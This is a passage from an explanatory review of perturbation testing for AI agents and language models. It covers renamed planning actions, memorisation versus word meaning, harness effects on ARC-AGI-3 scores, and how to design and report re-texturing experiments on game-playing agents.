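Accuracy can also fall because an alteration adds work. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports average drops of about 41% to 49% on disguised logic questions. One disguise replaces the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Anyone who needs to calculate with these numbers has to translate the names back first, so even a careful solver with no memory of the original question could lose accuracy.

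### What happens to a renamed action inside a model

Kharlapenko and colleagues studied the internals of QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, to find out how it processes new names. With ordinary names, the model solved 96% of 300 four-block puzzles and produced about 3,600 tokens per puzzle. With "attack", "feast" and the other names in the example above, it solved 35% and produced about 16,200 tokens per puzzle.

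Each layer of the network turns a word into a long list of numbers, called its representation. The researchers averaged the representations of each action's name over a stretch of the model's reasoning. They then subtracted the average for all four actions to isolate what was distinctive about each one. They repeated this for 14 sets of names.

During roughly the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the model's representations of the same action under different names became more alike, such as "attack" and "illuminate", which both stand for "pick up" in different sets. Representations of different actions moved apart. The representations developed in a similar direction when the model worked on the ordinary version. The model therefore seems to build a representation of what an action does in the puzzle, largely independent of its name.

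The researchers then tested whether these changes help the model solve puzzles. Early in its reasoning, they mixed in a representation from later on:

*new representation = ⅔ × current representation + ⅓ × later representation*

At one of the network's later layers, mixing in representations averaged over all the sets of names, then rescaling the result to the original length, raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points (p = 0.021). The gain is small, since the model's average accuracy across the 14 sets was about 25%.

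In a smaller exploratory test, however, the researchers deliberately mismatched the representations, for instance by giving "pick up" the one for "stack". In the later layers, this helped about as much as the correct match. The evidence that the representations change is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these changes enable the model to succeed.

QwQ-32B's base model, which lacks its reasoning training, adapted in much the same way when it processed the same text, so the ability to adapt a word's representation doesn't seem to come from that training. The training may help mainly by getting the model to produce enough text for the adaptation to happen.

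### Helpful meaning or memorised problems?

A model may do better with ordinary names because their meanings help, as a recognisable key helps a person. The word "unstack" suggests that one block is on another and that the action will remove it. But Blocksworld may also have been in the model's training data, and the familiar words may help it recall a solution. People in the 2018 study were playing a newly made game, so they couldn't have memorised how to win it. It is much harder to rule out memorisation in a model trained on a large share of the internet.

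Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks, so recall of particular answers is unlikely to explain their results. The models may still have recalled general methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, often solved Blocksworld with a well-known strategy, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks.

The two explanations predict different results in several tests:

| Test | If meaning helps | If the model recalls known problems |
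|---|---|---|
| Invent new rules, then compare sensible names with random ones | Sensible names give better results | Names make little difference |
| Rename a known problem with misleading words or with nonsense | Misleading words do more harm | Both do similar harm |
| Compare renamed problems that the model recognises with ones that it doesn't | Recognition matters little unless it restores the meanings | Losses are smaller where the model recognises the problem |

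The sets of names used by Kharlapenko and colleagues provide some evidence on the second test. The names below replace "pick up", "put down", "stack" and "unstack", in that order. The names of the facts also changed.

| New names | QwQ-32B's accuracy |
|---|---|
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
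| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| Random strings | 65% |

The third set nearly reverses the original meanings, since "release" stands for picking a block up and "separate" for stacking it. The model solved 7% of these puzzles, compared with 29% when the names were nonsense words. Recall alone would not explain this gap, which suggests that the meanings of words affect how well the model reasons. People were likewise slower with misleading pictures than with plain blocks.

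The researchers propose that the model finds it especially hard to detach words from their usual meanings when the words all come from one subject, such as gardening. The cooking words are an exception, because they also share a subject, but the model did about as well with them as with nonsense. It did better with "whisper" and "banish" than with nonsense, so having a meaning isn't always a disadvantage. With only one set of names of each kind, it's hard to tell which property of the words matters.

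When the names were random strings, QwQ-32B seems to have relied on memory. It recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld, matched the strings to the usual actions, and needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers suspect that its training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. They didn't find such recognition with the other names. So the same model can be misled by the meanings of names in one version of a problem and rely on memory in another.

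Corrêa and colleagues' results allow a version of the third test. They examined Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the model consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random strings, and never recognised the other four.

| Kinds of problem | Ordinary names | Random strings | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport) | 104 | 97 | 7 |
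| Not recognised (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner) | 141 | 134 | 7 |

The model lost seven tasks in each group, or 7% and 5%. If it depended heavily on recalling known problems, it should have lost more where it didn't recognise them. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different problems, and a model may use a resemblance without mentioning it. Still, the researchers are right that recall can't account for most of this model's success.

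Another possible test is to give the model a dictionary of the new names. If unfamiliar names are the only obstacle, the dictionary should remove most of the difficulty, much as translated pictures restored the *Breakout* agent's play. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the translation of every renamed term, its score rose only to 10%, compared with about 35% on the original problems. However, GPT-4 had to translate while it planned, whereas a separate network had already translated the *Breakout* agent's pictures. GPT-4's low score suggests that it couldn't reliably do both, so the result doesn't show whether it had relied on meaning or memory on the original problems.

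The most informative test would be the first one in the table, which uses unpublished rules. Suppose a model solves 70% of such problems with sensible names and 40% with random ones. It has no known problem to recall, so the sensible names probably helped through their meaning. If it solves 40% in both cases but loses 30 points when a famous problem gets new names, memory is the better explanation. Li also recommends testing models on entirely new axioms, since scrambled names leave the familiar structure of arithmetic in place.

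Researchers judge outside knowledge differently depending on the purpose of the test. Khouja and colleagues treat a model's knowledge of a real language as a way around the reasoning they want to measure. In the 2018 study, the researchers were investigating people's knowledge of keys. If a model scores lower after renaming, it was using something besides the stated rules. Whether that is a fault depends on whether that knowledge will be available and correct where people intend to use the model.

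### Games with nothing familiar in them

A model's knowledge of keys and doors is of little use in a game without recognisable objects. *ARC-AGI-3* uses abstract games for this reason. The player receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on these games in its most favourable set-up. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. It turned what it observed into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. This resembles EMPA, the theory-learning program described earlier, but EMPA's designers built in the language for its theories.

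Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a provider adapter, the harness also keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The later results in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
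|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. A model that can understand a game may therefore score low with the official harness because it loses its earlier reasoning.

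Constantin (2026) overstates the harness's role in her title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, because the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning and, according to ARC Prize, supplies no knowledge of the games. A person who had to start each move with only a few notes would probably do worse too. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

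According to *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*, a summary by New York University's engineering school, Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that people learn unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model, despite AI's victories in chess, Go and Atari games. They also suggest that closing this gap may be the truest test of human-level intelligence. The first claim no longer holds for the games in ARC-AGI-3, at least when speed is measured in actions. It may still hold for other games, because ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based and lets a model take as long as it likes over each move, while many commercial games demand quick reactions or many hours of play. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes games made for people as a broader and open-ended test.

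The number of actions is also only one measure of learning speed. It excludes the computation between moves, which made GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000. It also excludes what the model learned in pretraining, just as the human figures exclude people's earlier experience.

High scores on abstract games show that a model can manage without familiar objects, but not how much such objects would help it. Tsividis and colleagues' games of coloured blocks had the same limitation as a test of people. To measure the effect, researchers could redraw the ARC-AGI-3 games with recognisable keys, doors and hazards that match the rules, and give each version to fresh copies of the same model. If the model needed far fewer actions with the familiar pictures, it would depend on appearances much as people do. Researchers could also count reasoning tokens, since a model that needs few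 actions in either version might still need to think much longer about the abstract one.

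## How should a perturbation test be designed and read?

A perturbation test changes one feature of a task and measures the effect. The researcher should first decide which claim to test, because the claim determines what to measure. Each of the other steps rules out another reason the score might change.

### Start with the claim

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, make choosing the question the first step of any experiment. For a re-textured game, the usual claims call for different measurements:

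- **Learners use what they already know about how things look.** Give each version to new learners and compute the slowdown ratio.
- **A trained agent can still play when the picture changes.** Run it without further training and compute retention.
- **Earlier training helps an agent learn the altered game.** Continue its training and compute savings.
- **The agent looks for the key instead of following a fixed route.** Move the key and record where the agent goes.

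When the aim is to measure performance during learning, Patterson and colleagues recommend giving agents a fixed number of practice steps rather than a fixed number of attempts. In their example, one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first attempt, while another reaches the goal in 100. The first agent may then play almost perfectly on its second attempt and seem to learn faster, but it has had about 100 times as much practice. New textures can make early attempts longer, so counting attempts could hide a slowdown in learning.

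### Change only the picture

Keeping a game's rules in separate code is one way to avoid changing them by accident. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates game-like environments in three layers. The first holds the rules and the full state, the second controls which information the player receives, and the third controls how that information looks. A researcher can re-texture a game by editing only the third layer.

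The same study shows why the altered and original versions must come from the same game. In 8 of its 36 environments, the descriptions were misleading; for example, poison restored health. Seven language models did better in these environments, earning an average of 40.7% of the available reward compared with 34.9% in the others, but the two groups contained different games. When the researchers reversed only the displayed meanings in ordinary environments, performance fell by 68.8%, so they concluded that the misleading environments had probably been simpler to begin with.

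Each version should change one feature, such as the objects or the background. If a researcher changes both and the score falls, either change could be the cause. Once the separate effects are known, combined versions can show whether losing several cues at once causes a longer delay than the separate delays added together, as it did in the 2018 study.

### Check that it is still the same game

The simplest check is to record some winning and losing games as lists of button presses, then replay the same presses in the altered version. The hidden state and reward should match the original's after every press. The ARC Prize Foundation checks its own games in a similar way, by replaying recorded wins and losses (*ARC-AGI-3*). A random player that uses the same random numbers in both versions should also get exactly the same score.

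In a small game, software can map every state the player can reach and every action that leads from one state to another. If the maps of the original and re-textured versions match, the shortest solution is the same length in both. The software has to identify states by the game's internal record, since the pictures differ on purpose.

The next check is whether the new pictures hide anything the player needs. The researcher can draw every mapped state and search for different states that produce the same picture. This search should use the pictures that the agent receives, after any shrinking or conversion to greyscale. A common formula for greyscale brightness is:

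*brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue*

A pure red key, with red at 255 and green and blue at 0, has a brightness of 76. So does a dark green wall with green at 130 and red and blue at 0. A person can easily see the key against the wall, but the key disappears in the agent's picture because that picture records only brightness.

Pictures can also differ too little for a player to use the difference. A general score for how much a picture has changed won't reveal this. *TestifAI* (2026), which describes a method for testing neural networks on altered inputs, found that images with equal scores could be identifiable or unidentifiable. A better check is to train a small separate network to locate the key in each version. If it does equally well in both, the new picture still shows where the key is.

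### Use several pictures, including misleading ones

An agent may cope with blue blocks and fail with green ones, so a single re-texturing is weak evidence about re-texturing in general. The researcher can write a rule for acceptable textures and have a program select ten sets at random. Random selection also prevents the researcher from choosing, even unintentionally, textures that produce the expected result.

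*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of text games for language-model agents, uses a related kind of variation. Ten of its games repeat the same situation in every episode. Another ten change the visible situation each time but keep the core rule, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one solution.

Neutral textures, such as plain blocks, remove helpful cues, while misleading textures add false ones, for instance by swapping the pictures of the key and a skull that kills the player. For people and pretrained models, the difference between results with neutral and misleading textures shows how much the false cues hurt performance.

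Swapping textures between objects is also useful for testing agents trained from scratch, because the agent has already seen every texture. If such an agent fails when objects are replaced with plain blocks, it may simply be unable to process the new textures. If it walks into a skull that now looks like a key, it has learned to approach things that look like keys.

### Rule out a player that ignores the screen

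An agent that keeps its full score after a re-texturing may recognise ladders in any colour, or it may be repeating a memorised series of button presses and ignoring the screen. More re-texturings won't show which, since neither kind of agent would lose any points.

Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, analyse this problem with videos of a droplet falling past a ruler. A model has to report the droplet's speed, which it can work out from the distance in pixels, the ruler's scale and the frame rate. If the researcher relabels the ruler so that each pixel represents twice the distance, the reported speed should double. A model that tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler would give the same answer as before. So would a model that always answers 1.5 metres per second, and relabelling the ruler by a larger factor wouldn't distinguish the two.

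Enlarging the whole picture, including the ruler, does separate them. The correct speed and the constant answer stay the same, but a model that tracks the droplet without using the ruler outputs a higher speed, because the droplet crosses more pixels.

Khanbayov and colleagues prove that, for systems whose answer is a product of powers of the inputs, identifying how the system uses *n* inputs takes at least *n* independent kinds of change. Game-playing agents generally don't have this form, but too few kinds of change can also leave it unclear how they use their inputs. A researcher can add a test that keeps the original graphics and moves the key to another ledge. An agent that responds to the key should go to the new ledge, while one that repeats a route will climb to the old one.

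The researchers also calculated that a model could score at most a third without reading the ruler, because the test used three ruler settings equally often and a model could always report the same scale. When they told three models to report a fixed scale, all three scored exactly a third. Without that instruction, the models scored about zero. A score of a third could therefore look like partial success even if the model had not used the ruler.

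For a game, the matching figure is the best score that a fixed series of button presses can earn. Random play can score much less, as it did in Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game, so a researcher should report both scores.

*Eval Factsheets* (2025), a template for documenting AI evaluations, suggests trying out a test on systems known to be good or bad. The memoriser and the position agent imagined earlier would work well for this. If their retention were not about 0 and 1 respectively, the test would be faulty.

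### Have people play the same versions

If people can still play the altered game, the agent probably didn't fail because the game had become unplayable. How much practice people need beforehand depends on what is being measured. Each person should be new to the game when the measure is the slowdown ratio. To test retention, people should first practise on the original, as the agent did. A second group should keep playing the original throughout, so that the researcher can allow for the effects of further practice and fatigue.

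In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend collecting players' difficulty ratings as well as records of their play. The ratings can show, for example, that people found the game tiring to look at.

The number of people needed also depends on the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation had ten people try each of its games and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. That is enough to show that people can solve a game, but ten players per version would give only a rough estimate of how much a change slows people down. Researchers should also count the people who give up.

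### An invented case from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents that have mastered a key-and-door game can still play it with new graphics. The figures in this example are invented.

The researcher trains ten agents on the original game. A program then randomly picks five neutral re-texturings, each of which replaces everything on the screen. The same button presses produce the same results in every version, and no two game states look the same. Random play scores 10 in every version, and the best fixed series of button presses scores 25. The table gives scores averaged over the ten agents and, for the re-textured versions, over the five re-texturings as well.

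| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Score on the original | 300 |
| Score on the re-textured game | 30 |
| Score when a network translates the pictures back | 290 |
| Steps to learn the original from scratch | 10 million |
| Steps to learn the re-textured game from scratch | 10 million |
| Steps to fine-tune a trained agent on the re-textured game | 8 million |
| Practised people who stay with the original | 210 |
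| Practised people who switch to the re-textured game | 170 |

The main quantities are:

- *slowdown ratio = 10 ÷ 10 = 1*
- *retention = (30 − 10) ÷ (300 − 10) = 0.07*
- *retention with translation = (290 − 10) ÷ (300 − 10) = 0.97*
- *savings = 1 − 8 ÷ 10 = 0.2*

The agents lose about 93% of their advantage over random play. Their score of 30 is barely above the 25 that a player could earn without looking at the screen. People who switch keep (170 − 10) ÷ (210 − 10) = 80% of their advantage, so the new version is still quite playable.

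The translated score is mainly a check on the test, since a perfect translator would restore any agent's score, even a memoriser's. The score of 290 shows that the new pictures contain what the agents need and that the rules still suit their old way of playing, so the drop in score must come from how the agents respond to the new pictures.

The savings of 0.2 are uncertain. If learning times vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 million steps, and there are ten runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the time saved runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 million steps, so savings could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.39. Even 0.39 would be modest for agents that could play almost perfectly with a translator. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so it may overwrite the old skill while the agent learns to process the new pictures.

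To find out what the agents rely on, the researcher makes four more versions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the key, door and skulls redrawn as plain blocks | 280 |
| Pictures of the key and a skull exchanged | 275 |
| Only the platforms and ladders redrawn | 40 |
| Original graphics, key moved to another ledge | 35 |

The last score suggests that the agents do not understand the game well enough to recognise it when it looks different, even though the first two scores could suggest that they do. Recordings show that the agents climb to the old ledge in 80% of attempts, although the key is plainly visible elsewhere. They seem to use the platforms and ladders to locate the figure, and then follow a memorised route.

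The researcher can conclude that these agents lose their skill when the surroundings look different, and that the skill mostly applies to one layout. The slowdown ratio of 1 would not have shown either.

### What different patterns suggest

Other combinations of results need other explanations. In the table below, "people" means newcomers if the agent learns from scratch and practised players if it has already been trained.

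| Results | Likely reading | Rival explanation | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent not slowed from scratch, people slowed | People lost useful prior knowledge that the agent never had | The new picture is hard for human eyes but not for the network | Give people a legend that identifies the objects |
| Agent and people both slowed from scratch | The new picture is harder to process | Both relied on the same assumption, such as that similar things behave alike | Keep the picture as busy, but make objects of the same kind look alike again |
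| Agent not slowed from scratch, zero-shot score lost, fine-tuning quick, people unaffected | The agent can reuse much of its old skill once it adjusts to the new look | Any trained network would learn faster than a random one | Fine-tune an agent that was trained on an unrelated game |
| Agent not slowed from scratch, zero-shot score lost, fine-tuning slow, people unaffected | The agent's network is of little use with the new pictures | The skill is intact, but fine-tuning overwrites it | Translate the pictures and leave the agent unchanged |
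| Zero-shot score kept, people unaffected | The agent's skill doesn't depend on the changed feature | The agent ignores the screen, or its greyscale picture barely changed | Move the key, and inspect the pictures that the agent receives |
| Zero-shot score kept, people affected | The agent relies less than people do on what the objects look like | The agent has memorised the layout, while people still search for objects | Move the objects in the original graphics |
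| Zero-shot score lost, people affected too | The altered game is harder for any player | The agent and the people fail for different reasons | Train new agents and new people on the altered version, and compare their final scores |
| Score kept with plain blocks, lost with misleading pictures | The player acts on familiar meanings but can manage without them | The misleading pictures are harder to tell apart | Use equally detailed pictures with no meaning in the game, such as fruit and furniture |

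The two rows about fine-tuning need one more control, which is to restart training on the original game in the same way. A partly trained network can be a poor starting point even for the game it was trained on, as Tyo and Lipton found in *River Raid*. If training is slow on the original game too, the new textures aren't the cause.

Different patterns can also produce the same average. A retention of 0.5 could mean that the agent loses half its skill on every re-texturing, or that it keeps all its skill on half of them and loses all of it on the rest. In the second case, the tester could look for what the failed versions have in common.

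### Keep some versions unpublished

Once a version is public, developers can tune agents to it, and it may end up in a pretrained model's training data. The 2018 games have been playable online since the study appeared. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 of its games, kept 110 hidden, and gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which tested agents on the 25 public games, points out that a model could recognise an unnamed game from its pictures or from how the game responds to actions. Re-texturing removes only the first clue. Some familiarity is hard to avoid. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Gemini 3 used the correct code for turning numbers into colours in the foundation's earlier puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

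Researchers need to check what each part of an agent was trained on. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in video games. Its developers tested it on games it had not been trained to play from human recordings, but they had trained its image-processing networks on pictures from some of those games. Such a test is weak evidence of how well the agent copes with unfamiliar graphics.

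*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes drawing changes at random for each evaluation and publishing the random seeds only afterwards. Developers then know what kinds of change to expect but not the exact versions, and other researchers can reproduce the test once the seeds are published. Ying and colleagues recommend generating new games continually, because even a hidden game stops being new to agents that have played it. New textures are much easier to produce than new games, but they leave the rules familiar.

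### Report every run

A report should say how many runs the researcher started, how many reached the target score, and how many steps each run was allowed. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers often exclude animals that perform poorly, partly because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge that would easily justify dropping a bad run. If an agent fails to learn an altered version in three runs out of ten, the results should include those three runs.

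The researcher should also decide in advance when to measure the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) re-examined two Atari agents, DER and CURL. CURL had seemed better, but its developers had used an evaluation that favoured high scores. Under the same evaluation, DER scored far above CURL's published result. In a perturbation test, taking the best score on each version of the game separately would likewise hide some of the drop in score between them.

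Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting each average with an interval computed by bootstrap. A program draws runs at random from the actual results, allowing repeats, and takes their average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. They warn that the method is less useful for a few runs on a single game.

The 50 scores from testing ten agents on five re-texturings aren't independent, because a weak agent will score low on all five. The program should therefore draw whole agents, each with its full set of scores. To support a claim about re-texturings in general, it should draw the re-texturings at random too, though with only five of them the interval will be rough.

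Agarwal and colleagues also favour the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores to limit the influence of extreme results. They suggest plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, which keeps total failures visible. They urge researchers to publish the results of every run so that others can analyse them differently.

For a pretrained model, the report should describe the harness and confirm that it was the same for every version of the game. In a variant of one ARC game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-built harness and 0% without it. In another game, it scored 0% with or without it. If the harness contains advice about keys and doors, re-texturing the game also makes that advice harder to apply, and the score may fall for that reason alone.
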